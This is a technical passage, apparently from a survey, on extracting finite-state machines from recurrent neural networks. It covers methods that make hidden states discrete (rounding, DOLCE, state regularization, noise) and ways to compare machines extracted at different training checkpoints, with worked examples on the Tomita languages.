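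Zeng and colleagues got round this by using one function to run the network and another to train it. To run it, they compute

h_i(t) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t−1)),  s_i(t) = 0.8 if h_i(t) ≥ 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise.

Here f is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The current symbol determines which set of weights w_ij applies. Only the rounded values s_i pass to the next step. To compute the gradient, however, they use the slope of the sigmoid, h(1 − h), in place of the slope of the rounding function.

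For example, suppose a unit has h = 0.475, so that s = 0.2, and the loss would be lower if s were 0.8. The true slope is zero, but the substitute slope is 0.475 × 0.525, or about 0.25, so training pushes the unit up towards the threshold. A unit at h = 0.018 has a substitute slope of only 0.018 and moves much more slowly. The substitute slope indicates which way to move and roughly how close the unit is to switching. The journal version, *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), calls the substitute slope a "heuristic hint", which is a fair description because a step in this direction does not always lower the loss.

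The rounded networks learned the same languages but took about 30 per cent more epochs on average. The comparison is slightly uneven because an ordinary network finished training when its error on every string was below 0.2, while a rounded one had to reach an error of zero. For Tomita 4, the rounded network ended up with six hidden points, giving a six-state machine that minimisation reduced to the correct four states.

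Rounding has a large advantage for monitoring because it makes it possible to extract a machine that matches the network exactly, including its mistakes, at any checkpoint. The network rounds its units from the first epoch, so its hidden states are always isolated points, and a breadth-first search over them will find the whole machine. None of the methods in the previous section can guarantee an exact match for a half-trained network. However, Zeng and colleagues show only machines from the end of training.

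The machine may still be large. With two values per unit, four units allow at most 16 states, but 20 units allow about a million, and a half-trained network might visit many of them. Stability also doesn't make the rule correct, since a rounded network that has learned the wrong rule will apply it consistently to strings of any length.

A finite number of states is also too few for some languages, such as balanced brackets nested to any depth. In *Discrete recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth gave the rounded network an external stack of discrete symbols so that it could learn such languages.

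### DOLCE

Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, describe a gentler method called DOLCE (dynamic on-line clustering and state extraction), which pulls each hidden state towards a set of learned centres. The pull is weak at the start of training and grows stronger as the training error falls. Because the pull is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system.

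Das and Mozer assume that the task needs a finite set of true states, c_1 to c_T, each of which is a point in the hidden space. The network's weights are inaccurate, so the hidden state h that it computes is a true state plus random noise. They take the noise to be Gaussian, which makes the distribution of hidden states a mixture of T bell-shaped bumps:

p(h) = Σ_i q_i (2πσ_i²)^(−H/2) exp(−|h − c_i|² / 2σ_i²).

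H is the number of hidden units, σ_i² is the spread of the noise around centre i, and q_i is the prior probability of centre i, meaning its probability before the network computes h. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability that the true state was i, given the observed h:

p(i|h) = q_i p(h|i) / Σ_j q_j p(h|j).

The most natural next step would be to replace h with the most probable centre. But that is another form of rounding, with the same flat loss. DOLCE instead uses the average of all the centres, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

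ĥ = Σ_i c_i p(i|h).

The network uses ĥ in place of h for everything that follows, including the next step.

#### A worked example

For example, suppose two states have equal priors, with the "even" state centred at (0.1, 0.2) and the "odd" state at (0.9, 0.3). If the network computes h = (0.6, 0.3), the squared distance from h is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26 to the even centre and 0.3² = 0.09 to the odd centre.

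If σ² = 0.1 for both centres, the odd centre is exp((0.26 − 0.09)/0.2) = 2.34 times as probable as the even one. The posterior probabilities are therefore 0.70 for odd and 0.30 for even, and

ĥ = 0.30 × (0.1, 0.2) + 0.70 × (0.9, 0.3) = (0.66, 0.27).

The result depends heavily on the spread:

| σ² | p(even given h) | p(odd given h) | ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | (0.52, 0.25) |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.66, 0.27) |
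| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | (0.90, 0.30) |

When the spread is large, ĥ lies close to the midpoint between the centres, but when the spread is small, ĥ lies almost exactly on the odd centre, even though h was some way off. DOLCE prevents drift this way because, once the spread is small, each step removes nearly all the error from the step before.

#### How the states harden and disappear

Das and Mozer tie the spread to the training error E. They write σ_i² = exp(a_i)/β, where training adjusts a separate a_i for each centre, and make β proportional to 1/E. If E falls tenfold and the a_i stay the same, every σ_i² also falls tenfold, which is one row down in the table. As E approaches zero, ĥ approaches the most probable centre and the states become discrete.

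The number of centres is harder to choose, because the researcher usually doesn't know how many states the task needs. DOLCE starts with more than enough, at random positions, with equal priors and large spreads. It then minimises

C = E − λ Σ_i q_i ln q_i.

The added term is the entropy of the priors multiplied by a constant, λ. Four centres with equal priors have an entropy of 1.39, two have 0.69 and a single centre has 0. Spreading the probability over more centres increases this term, so the prior of a centre that does little to reduce the error tends to shrink towards zero, which removes the centre. If the initial number of centres was too small, the error never reaches zero, and the researcher starts again with more.

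Because the spread is tied to the error, the states are least discrete early in training, when the network makes most of its mistakes. In the middle row of the table, a monitor that assigned h to its nearest centre would record "odd", but the network continues from (0.66, 0.27), which is neither state. A machine extracted at such a checkpoint is only an approximation, much like one from k-means. Hardening also doesn't prove that the network has learned the right rule, because E measures the error on the training strings, and a network that had merely memorised them would harden too.

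#### The test on the Tomita languages

Das and Mozer compared five methods on all seven Tomita languages:

- an ordinary recurrent network
- a network with rigid rounding during training, similar to that of Zeng and colleagues
- a network whose hidden states they clustered and snapped to the cluster centres only after training
- DOLCE with a simpler clustering algorithm that takes no account of the training error
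- DOLCE with the Gaussian mixture.

For each language they used 50 to 150 training strings, half of them in the language, with a maximum length between 5 and 10 symbols. They trained each method ten times from different random weights and tested every network on 3,000 new strings. Both versions of DOLCE made fewer mistakes than the other methods, and the version using a Gaussian mixture consistently did better than the one using simpler clustering.

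Das and Mozer report the results as bar charts. They replaced any run that failed to converge, so the comparison shows how well each method generalises once it has learned the training set, but gives little information about how often each method learns it. They also counted the networks' errors rather than comparing machines extracted from them, so the test is stronger evidence for DOLCE as a way to learn a language than as a way to monitor learning.

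They also mention early results on real records of software development, where DOLCE predicted the next operation at least three times more accurately than a standard recurrent network. They doubted that a small automaton could describe these data. Discrete states can therefore help a network even when the task has no simple finite-state rule, so someone monitoring training shouldn't take good performance as a sign that one exists.

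### State-regularized networks

A more recent design keeps the learned centres but drops the model of the noise. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, let an ordinary recurrent unit compute a vector u_t, then compare it with k learned centres s_1 to s_k:

α_i = exp(u_t · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_t · s_j / τ),  h_t = Σ_i α_i s_i.

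The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the centre with the largest dot product. If the dot products with two centres are 3 and 1, the first centre gets a weight of 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.5. DOLCE makes the weighting sharper as the error falls, whereas here τ normally stays at 1 and the network has to learn vectors that give one centre most of the weight. This method also has no penalty on the number of centres.

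As τ approaches 0, the hidden state becomes one of the k centres, and the next centre depends only on the current one and the input symbol. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert prove that the network's transitions are then those of a finite automaton. The proof requires the hidden state to be the network's only memory. This is true of a GRU but not of an LSTM, which also has a cell state.

To extract the machine, they run the network on a set of strings, assign each step to the centre with the largest α_i, and choose each transition by majority vote, as in k-means extraction. They note that this can be done at every epoch during training. But because τ is 1 rather than 0, the vote can still hide disagreements in a half-trained network. Recording the average of the largest α_i at each checkpoint would help, since a value well below 1 means that the network is between states and the machine is unreliable.

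In their test, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert first trained an ordinary GRU with 100 units on each Tomita language. For Tomita 1 to 4 and 7, it reached perfect training accuracy within an hour, and they then trained a state-regularized GRU with 50 centres on each of these languages. All five state-regularized networks yielded the correct minimal automaton and used only as many centres as it has states, which is impressive because nothing penalised using more. But the test left out Tomita 5 and 6, the two languages on which k-means had failed with ordinary GRUs, so it doesn't show whether state regularization would have solved that problem.

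### Noise instead of centres

A network can also develop discrete states without any centres or rounding. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) add random noise to the input of each hidden unit during training. The units use the tanh function, which rises steeply around 0 and levels off near −1 and 1. Noise of 0.5 moves a unit's output from 0 to 0.46 if its input is 0, but by less than 0.01 if its input is 3. A unit's output is therefore reliable only near −1 or 1, so training pushes it towards those values.

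They combine the noise with a penalty on large weights, which pushes unneeded units towards 0. Noise has the most effect at 0, so the two would conflict. To avoid this, they multiply the noise by the unit's previous output, so a unit whose previous output was 0 receives no noise.

On Tomita 3, only 4 of the network's 20 hidden units stayed active, each with a value close to −1 or 1. The hidden states formed eight tight clusters, and minimisation reduced the eight-state machine to the correct five states. A network that learned to add numbers in base 4 had 14 clusters. Only one of its units fed back into the hidden layer, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández infer that this unit stores the carry, the only information the network must keep from one digit to the next.

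They also tested stability more thoroughly than the earlier studies. On Tomita 3 and another language, they trained 20 networks on strings of at most 100 symbols and tested each on 100 strings of a million symbols. The networks' accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, whereas a standard LSTM began to fail on Tomita 3 after roughly 300,000 symbols. When random disturbances pushed the hidden states out of their clusters, the states returned to the right clusters within a few steps. This recovery is direct evidence that each step shrinks errors, as in the stable version of the drift example.

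Noise constrains the network less than a fixed set of centres does, and extraction needs no artificial grid. However, Oliva and Lago-Fernández analysed each network only after it had reached perfect accuracy. If the clusters form late in training, monitoring the early checkpoints would still require an ordinary extraction method.

### A robot controller built around its own automaton

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, apply a related idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. Their system, ENAP, alternates between extracting a machine and training a network around it. Each round has two stages:

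1. An encoder turns camera images and joint positions into feature vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups these into symbols. A recurrent network summarises the history of symbols and actions, and a version of L* builds a machine with probabilistic transitions from the summaries.
2. The machine stays fixed while training adjusts the encoder and a second network. The machine proposes a rough action, and the second network corrects it. An extra term in the loss pulls the feature vectors towards their cluster centres.

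The next round extracts a new machine from the adjusted features. Pan and colleagues alternate between extracting a machine and adjusting the features because clustering blocks the gradient, as it did for Zeng and colleagues. On a simulated peg-insertion task, ENAP succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the best policy they trained without a machine.

ENAP is only a partial example of discrete states forming during learning. The pull towards centres acts on the features that describe what the robot observes, while the recurrent network's hidden states are under a looser pressure. The network's loss draws the hidden states of consecutive steps together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when it changes. This encourages the hidden states to form groups, but a separate extraction step still produces the machine's states. The machine helps control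 the robot as well as describing a network, but it doesn't include the second network's corrections, so a monitor that read only the machine would miss them. Pan and colleagues found that the machine's structure is sensitive to the settings and differs between encoders, so a change from one round to the next doesn't necessarily mean that the robot has learned a different way to do the task.

### The cost of readable states

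Making the states more discrete can make the network less accurate. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert tried three versions of their method on handwritten digits, which the network read one pixel at a time, and on film reviews, which it classified as positive or negative. All the networks in the table are LSTMs whose gates can also read the cell state:

| Version | Errors on digits | Errors on reviews |
|---|---|---|
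| No state regularization | 1.5% | 10.3% |
| Weighted average of the centres | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Nearly all weight on one centre | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| Random choice of centre | 6.7% | 11.0% |

The weighted average improved the results but is the hardest to read as an automaton, because the hidden state can lie anywhere between the centres. The two more discrete versions did worse than a network without regularization. State-regularized GRUs, for which the proof of equivalence holds, made errors on 13.6 per cent of the digits and had not converged after the same number of epochs.

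Discrete hidden states can also lead a network to store information in parts that the machine doesn't cover. On balanced brackets, a state-regularized LSTM mostly used two centres, one for "accept" and one for "reject", whether it had 2 centres available or 50. It kept count of the open brackets in its cell state, which helped it to generalise. After training on brackets nested up to 5 deep, it made errors on 0.1 per cent of strings nested 10 to 20 deep, compared with 33.4 per cent for an ordinary LSTM. A two-state machine shows almost nothing of how the network does this, so a monitor would have to track the cell state as well.

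The designer's choices also affect how the number of states changes during training. A network with ten centres can't pass through a stage with a hundred states, even if an ordinary network would. In DOLCE, the entropy penalty removes centres, so a falling count may reflect the penalty rather than a simpler rule. The two explanations are hard to separate because the count can also fall without a penalty. Merrill and Tsilivis found that the machines they extracted from ordinary networks on Tomita 1 to 6 tended to shrink as training continued. An ordinary network is therefore better for studying how states appear and merge naturally.

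Whether these changes matter for monitoring depends on which network people will eventually use. If they use the discrete network, the machine describes the right network, and the main drawbacks are longer training and perhaps some loss of accuracy. If the discrete network is only a readable substitute for an ordinary one, its machine is indirect evidence. A researcher could train both networks on the same data and compare their answers at each checkpoint, including on strings much longer than the training strings, where an ordinary network is most likely to drift. The machine is wrong about the ordinary network on any string where the two networks disagree.

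## Comparing the machines extracted at different checkpoints

All the extraction methods so far assume that the network stays the same, so no training may take place until the extraction has finished. Jacobsson lists this among the methods' shared but rarely stated requirements. Suppose a researcher recorded hidden states throughout an epoch while training continued. A 1 might lead from region A to region B at the start and from A to region C at the end, because the function f had changed. A region that is too coarse produces the same inconsistency, so an extraction algorithm might split A unnecessarily. The network must also be deterministic, so the researcher should switch off any random noise that training adds.

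Extraction during training produces one machine for each checkpoint, and anyone monitoring the network has to work out what changed from one to the next. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest comparing machines from different checkpoints to see how a network's strategy evolves. Their own analysis compares only the machines' sizes and accuracies, which avoids the hardest part, matching the states of the later machine to those of the earlier one.

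### Why position is a poor guide

Matching states by their position in the hidden space is the obvious way to compare two machines, but it can show changes where the network's behavior has stayed the same. In the invented parity network with three hidden states, the states were A at (0.1, 0.2), B at (0.9, 0.3) and C at (0.45, 0.6), and the first unit served as the output. Suppose that in a later version the two units have exchanged roles, so that the states are at (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.45) and the second unit serves as the output. The network gives the same answers as before, but if each unit's range is cut in half, B and C have swapped cells. Matching by cell would make it look as if two states had reversed their outputs and the start state had a new transition on 1.

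Hidden units are unlikely to swap roles completely between neighbouring checkpoints, because training changes the weights in small steps. Between two training runs with different random seeds, nothing makes the units take the same roles. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, point out that reordering the hidden units within a layer never changes what a deep network computes.

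Within a single run, gradual drift is the more likely problem. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. The hidden vector is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁,

so the weights can change continuously, moving every hidden vector, while the output stays exactly the same. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items while arranging the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. A recurrent network with nonlinear units has less freedom than this, but their simulations found the same separation between hidden vectors and outputs in nonlinear networks.

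Comparing cluster positions can also miss a real change. If training turned a network that reports the last symbol into one that computes parity, its two clusters could stay exactly where they were. Matching clusters by label doesn't work either, because k-means numbers them arbitrarily, so cluster 3 at one checkpoint may be unrelated to cluster 3 at the next.

### Comparing behaviour instead

A state's future behaviour gives it an identity that doesn't depend on where it lies. Two states match if they give the same outputs on every continuation, even if they come from different checkpoints. For whole machines, the comparison goes as follows:

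1. Minimise both machines.
2. Start both machines in their start states and feed them the same symbols, recording each pair of states they reach together. These pairs are the joint states. Explore them in order of string length until no new pairs appear.
3. If the two machines give the same output in every joint state, they behave identically. Otherwise, report the shortest string that leads to a joint state in which they differ.
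4. Count how many strings of each length lead to such a joint state.

For example, suppose the machine from an early checkpoint reports the last symbol, with output 0 before any symbol arrives, and the machine from a later checkpoint reports parity. Both have two states, so there are at most four joint states, and the walk finds all of them:

| Joint state | Early output | Later output | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
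|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (start): last symbol not 1, even | 0 | 0 | P | Q |
| Q: last symbol 1, odd | 1 | 1 | R | S |
| R: last symbol 0, odd | 0 | 1 | R | S |
| S: last symbol 1, even | 1 | 0 | P | Q |

The machines agree in P and Q and differ in R and S. Strings of one symbol lead only to P or Q, so the machines agree on all of them. The first string that distinguishes them is 10, which leads to R. Of the four strings with two symbols, one leads to each joint state, so the machines differ on half of them. They also differ on half the strings at every greater length, because each joint state can be reached from two joint states, which keeps the number of strings leading to each equal. The machines agree exactly when the symbols before the last one contain an even number of 1s, which is true of half the strings of any length above one.

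This takes very little computation. Two machines with m and n states have at most mn joint states, and if they differ at all, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. For two machines with 100 states each, these limits are 10,000 joint states and 198 symbols. The counts in step 4 are exact because they are sums of the numbers of strings that reach each joint state, with no sampling.

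#### Which strings count

The share of strings on which two machines differ depends on the length of the strings. The table also compares parity with the stuck network's machine, which outputs "odd" from the third 1 onward. It then compares Tomita 1, which accepts only strings of 1s, with a machine that rejects everything, as a network might early in training.

| Length | Last symbol and parity | Stuck machine and parity | Reject everything and Tomita 1 |
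|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 46% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% |

If only strings of four symbols were tested, the second and third comparisons would look equally close, although on long strings the stuck machine is wrong half the time and the machine that rejects everything is almost always right. But if half the test strings belonged to Tomita 1, the machine that rejects everything would be wrong on half of them. Jacobsson asks which input sequences to use, and how to weight them, when measuring the distance between two extracted machines, and doubts that there is a single good answer. The thesis suggests choosing a measure to suit the purpose. For example, if networks predict critical events in an industrial plant, the distance between them could depend on the situations in which they predict one. For general monitoring,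 it seems best to report the share separately for each length, along with the share on strings like those the network will process in use.

#### Which states split or merged

Matching states by all their future outputs can be too strict to describe a gradual change, because a single altered transition changes the future outputs of every state that can lead to it. None of the stuck machine's four states has the same future outputs as either parity state, even though the two machines agree on every string of up to three symbols.

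The joint states give a more useful description because they show where strings that used to share a state now lead. If training corrects the stuck network, the strings with no 1s and the strings with two 1s, which used to lead to different states, now both lead to "even", so those two states have merged. The strings with three or more 1s used to share one state and now lead to "odd" or "even", so that state has split. In a complete machine every string leads to some state, so a state can't disappear unless its strings now lead to other states. If a state seems to disappear from a machine built from sampled strings, the sampled strings may just no longer reach it.

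These mergers are changes in the minimised machines. Running the same walk on the unminimised machines would also show the network regrouping hidden states that have the same future, but would pick up more noise from the extraction.

### Telling a real change from an artefact

Two extracted machines may differ because of the extraction rather than the network, and such a difference can be as large as one caused by a real change in the network. For example, k-means produced two machines from the same weights of the stuck network, one using strings of seven symbols and the other strings of eight. The machines first differ on the string 11, and they disagree on 49.6 per cent of strings of eight symbols.

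The quickest check is to run both saved networks on the distinguishing string. If the machines differ on 11 but the networks don't, at least one machine is wrong. This example has only one network, which outputs "even" on 11, so the machine that outputs "odd" is wrong. If the networks differ, the researcher has found a real change in behaviour, even if the machines are wrong on other strings.

This check can't find changes in the network that neither machine reflects, so a monitor also needs a fixed set of probe strings to run directly on the network at every checkpoint. If two networks differ on 1 per cent of the strings from which the researcher draws the probes, 300 random probes have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of these. The set should include strings longer than the training strings, because ordinary networks tend to drift on them. A separate list of all the distinguishing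 strings found so far is also worth keeping. Running it on every saved checkpoint shows when the network's answer to each string changed and whether it changed back.

Repeating the extraction on one checkpoint shows how much machines extracted from the same network vary. Suppose a researcher extracts five machines from each of two checkpoints, using the same five random seeds for each. This gives ten pairs of machines within each checkpoint and 25 pairs across them. If machines from the same checkpoint differ on 8 per cent of the probes on average, and machines from different checkpoints differ on 9 per cent, this is very little evidence of a change. If the figures are 1 and 9 per cent, a change is much more likely.

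#### Fixed settings can still favour some checkpoints

Keeping the settings fixed removes one source of artefacts, but the same setting can suit a late checkpoint better than an early one. An example is κ, the tolerance in the state-merging algorithm of Merrill and Tsilivis. They prove that, for a network with d hidden units, two states similar enough to merge have the same fully saturated version, with every unit at −1 or 1, provided that

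√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε).

Here ε is the largest distance between a hidden state and its saturated version, after scaling both to length 1. With 100 units and ε = 0.05, κ must be below 0.005. Their default of κ = 0.01 satisfies the condition only while ε is below about 0.029, and no value of κ satisfies it if ε reaches 0.1.

Since ε is usually largest early in training, an apparent change in the machine could come from wrong mergers that stop as ε falls. Lowering κ at the early checkpoints would introduce a different inconsistency. It is better to record ε at every checkpoint, extract with two or three fixed values of κ, and trust only changes that appear with every value.

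#### How far apart to take the snapshots

Comparing machines from two checkpoints can't show what happened between them. Wang and colleagues' networks for Tomita 5, for example, went from thousands of errors to none within ten epochs. A monitor with a checkpoint every 100 epochs would detect such a change but could only locate it to within 100 epochs, and it could miss a rule that the network followed briefly in between.

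Saving weights takes little computation compared with extracting machines, so a researcher can save many checkpoints and extract from only a few. When two machines differ, the researcher can extract one from the checkpoint halfway between them, see which half of the interval contains a change, and repeat. Ten further extractions would narrow an interval of 1,000 saved checkpoints to two neighbouring ones. This finds one change and may miss others, particularly if the network's behaviour changes and later changes back, so the researcher should still run the probe strings on every checkpoint.

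### Extracting a machine for the difference

Comparing two extracted machines combines the errors of both. Jacobsson proposes avoiding this by treating the two networks as one system. Both networks read the same symbols, the joint hidden state is their two hidden states side by side, and the output records whether they agree. A machine extracted from this system directly describes when the two networks differ. Jacobsson has in mind networks trained on the same task, but two frozen checkpoints of one network would work equally well.

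Jacobsson also suggests using the logarithm of the number of states in this machine as the distance between two networks. Identical networks need only one state, which always outputs "agree", so their distance is log 1 = 0. The last-symbol and parity networks need the four joint states in the table above, which gives log 4, or 1.39. The stuck and parity networks need five, which gives 1.61. By this measure, the stuck network is further from parity than the last-symbol network, even though it agrees with parity on every string of up to three symbols. The distance measures how complicated the difference between two networks is, not how often they disagree. It also has a serious weakness, because Jacobsson counts a direct translation of one output into another as no difference. If a network reversed every answer, the machine would need only one state, which always outputs "disagree", and the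 distance would be zero.

Reading the difference machine is therefore more useful than counting its states. It shows which strings cause disagreement, and the researcher doesn't have to match any states. However, the joint hidden space has twice as many dimensions, and Jacobsson acknowledges that extraction may not finish if either network behaves chaotically.

### Treating training itself as a state machine

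Comparing neighbouring checkpoints describes one training run. Jacobsson also proposes a method for describing many runs at once, called CrySSMEx² because it uses the CrySSMEx extractor at two levels. With a fixed learning rate and training set, each epoch turns one set of weights into another predictably, so training is itself a system whose state is the complete set of weights and whose transitions are epochs.

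The method first extracts a machine from every network that appears during training, then groups networks whose machines behave identically into one class. This grouping is necessary because, as Jacobsson notes, completely different weights can produce the same behaviour, while a small change in weights can alter behaviour greatly. CrySSMEx then runs on the training process, using each network's class as the output. In the resulting machine, each state is a set of networks with the same behaviour, and the transitions show how training moves networks between these sets.

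For example, suppose several runs on the parity task all begin by outputting the last symbol. Some then get stuck after the third 1 before learning parity, while others learn parity directly. The networks that output the last symbol all behave alike but develop differently with further training, so CrySSMEx would split their class into two regions of weight space. It splits regions of hidden states for the same reason. A monitor could then use a network's region to predict whether it would get stuck. Jacobsson hoped the method would also show how training sometimes "forgets" a successful solution and moves on to a worse one. Giles and colleagues had already observed a network passing through a sequence of such classes.

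Jacobsson thought the idea would be fairly straightforward to test despite two obstacles, the computing time and the enormous size of the weight space. With 100 runs of 100 epochs each, the method needs 10,000 extractions, which would take about three and a half days at the speed of L* on imperfectly trained networks in the comparison by Weiss and colleagues. The size of the weight space is the harder problem, because even a small network has thousands of weights and 100 runs cover very little of that space.

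Two further difficulties seem likely. The method requires deterministic training, but training is not deterministic when the examples are presented in a random order. Half-trained networks also make irregular mistakes, so nearly every network might need a separate class, which would make the extracted machine little more than a list of checkpoints. Grouping networks by their answers to a fixed set of probe strings would give fewer classes.

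#### Learning the states from weight statistics

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, also describe training as a state machine but define the states differently. They trained networks on five tasks, usually with 40 random seeds each, and used a hidden Markov model, which represents a sequence of measurements as the output of a system that moves between a few unseen states with fixed probabilities. They fitted the model to 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. Fitting it to the weights themselves was infeasible because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of weights. They chose the number of states with a criterion that favours simpler models.

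One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. All runs started in one state and ended in another, but they took different routes. Runs that went there directly learned soonest, and runs that passed through two extra states took longest. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 98 per cent of the variation in how long learning took. But they calculated this from complete runs, and say that it is not a forecast from the early part of a run. On a standard image task, every run followed the same path, and the time spent in each state explained almost none of the variation.

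They found that the map depends on the training setup as well as the task. When they added layer normalisation, which keeps the sizes of the activations steady, and used smaller batches, the addition network learned around 30 times faster and all its runs followed the same path.

The states in Hu and colleagues' models don't correspond to behaviour, which limits their value for tracking rules. In the original addition experiment, the starting state includes both the untrained network and the network that has memorised its training examples, although the two give quite different answers. CrySSMEx² would put them in separate classes. However, the statistical method needs much less computation and works on networks from which no one can extract an automaton. None of the five tasks used a recurrent network, but to study one, a researcher could fit the same kind of model to measurements of the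 extracted machines, such as the share of probe strings on which each machine differs from the previous one. This would still require many training runs, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical for very large models.

Redman and colleagues compare whole training runs without dividing them into states. They fit a linear model that predicts each set of weights from earlier ones, then compare the model's eigenvalues, which describe how quickly different patterns in the weights grow, shrink or oscillate. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the eigenvalues. Using 25 networks of each size, they found that networks with 5 hidden units learned differently from networks with 40, while networks with 10 were closer to those with 40. The comparison can show that two runs are learning differently, but it doesn't identify any rule that only one of them has learned.

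### Measures that compare whole representations

Researchers more often compare networks by their hidden states as a whole, without naming any states. Canonical correlation analysis takes the hidden states of two networks run on the same inputs and finds a pair of directions, one in each hidden space, along which they correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs and combines all the correlations into one score. Reordering, rotating or stretching the hidden space doesn't change the score, so the method still works for the network whose units exchanged roles.

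But such a score can miss a change in the network's answers. Suppose that at two checkpoints one hidden unit stores the parity and another stores the last symbol, but the output depends on the last symbol at the first checkpoint and on the parity at the second. Any measure based only on the hidden states gives a perfect match because they are identical, yet the answers differ on half of all strings with two or more symbols. Such a measure can also show a difference between networks that give the same answers. For example, a network that counts 1s in four states and one that uses two states can both compute parity, though their hidden states differ.

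Braun and colleagues prove that both errors can occur in linear networks, and they identify conditions that make the comparison more reliable. When the weights are as small as the task allows, the training data completely determine the similarities between hidden vectors. Networks that withstand noise in their weights must also use hidden vectors that reflect the task. Good performance on new data or resistance to noise in the inputs doesn't guarantee this. Similarity scores may therefore be more meaningful for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, although the proofs don't cover recurrent networks.

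#### Comparing the dynamics

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how hidden states change over time. For each network, it combines the hidden states from several successive steps into longer vectors and fits a matrix A that predicts the next vector from the current one. The distance between networks x and y is

d = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection. Finding the best C is slow, which is a disadvantage when there are many checkpoints to compare. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, speed up this search and choose the size of A automatically. In their tests on a network whose stable states form a ring, the distance ignored changes in the ring's shape but increased when they turned the ring into a line.

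*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that DSA can track learning. They trained recurrent networks to compare two stimuli and, after a delay, choose the stronger or the weaker one. Some networks were first trained on parts of the task. They divided training into six periods and compared each network with one trained only on the full task, which gave 3,456 pairs. Networks with more similar dynamics tended to have more similar accuracy, whereas two measures that compare only the shape of the hidden states' paths did not show the expected relationship. But DSA distance explained only 12 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap, and networks with equal accuracy could still be far apart in DSA distance. The relationship is too weak to infer a change in behaviour from a change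 in DSA distance alone.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Beyond DSA*. They say that two systems f and g perform the same computation if some one-to-one relabelling h of the states satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x, so that relabelling after a step gives the same result as relabelling before it. A small DSA distance doesn't prove that two networks compute alike, because the rotation that aligns their matrices needn't correspond to any such relabelling. Nor does a large distance prove that they compute differently, since a relabelling needn't correspond to a rotation.

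Godara and colleagues propose searching only through alignments that come from possible relabellings. In their tests, this method recognised equivalent systems that DSA judged to be different, but they always supplied a family of relabellings that included the right one. That can't be guaranteed for two checkpoints of an unfamiliar network. The search is easy for minimised automata, because their start states must correspond and following each symbol then determines every other pair. The walk through joint states does this search and also requires the outputs to match.

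DSA also uses the same matrix A for every input symbol, whereas a parity network's whole rule is to treat a 0 and a 1 differently. The result of DSA is a single number. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), for example, studies models trained on a set of short memory tasks and averages its DSA distances over 12 tasks and all pairs of random seeds. Such an average can show that one group of networks is more varied than another, but it can't give a researcher a string to test, such as 10.

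Measures of hidden states can also miss learning elsewhere in the network. When Guilhot and colleagues applied DSA to Mamba, a newer recurrent design, most of the trained networks had hidden dynamics similar to those of untrained ones. They suggest that Mamba learned these simple tasks mainly in the layers that read the hidden state, though they describe this result as exploratory. If they are right, a monitor that compared only hidden states would have shown almost no change while the network learned the task. Running the probe strings through the whole network would have detected the learning.

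## How the number of extracted states changes during training

The simplest record of repeated extraction is the number of states in the machine extracted at each checkpoint. This number leaves out most of what a full comparison of the machines would show, but it is easy to plot next to the loss. Few researchers have published such curves, and most of the evidence comes from the Tomita languages.

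### The curve for Tomita 4

Giles and colleagues plotted the number of extracted states over about 70 epochs as a second-order network with four hidden units learned Tomita 4. They extracted machines with several grid sizes and counted the states before and after minimisation. The count started small, rose, and then fell to a constant value as the network learned the language. Finer grids gave more states during learning, but once the network had learned the language, the minimised machine had the correct four states whatever the grid size.

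The height of the peak means little because it depends on the grid. With two intervals per unit, for example, the count can't exceed 16.

The training procedure may also have contributed to the rise. Giles and colleagues started each network on a small part of the training set. When it had learned those strings or reached the epoch limit, they added ten strings it still got wrong. If they trained the Tomita 4 network this way, some of the new states may have appeared because the network had new strings to fit. The curve also covers only one network, trained on one easy language.

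### A ten-state language

The results were less tidy for the unknown language, which needed ten states. Giles and colleagues trained four networks on 1,000 strings, two with six hidden units and two with ten. Both of the larger networks and one of the smaller ones learned the training set within 1,000 epochs. Giles and colleagues then tested these three on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, and the networks usually got less than 1 per cent wrong. The correct extracted machine makes no mistakes on strings of any length.

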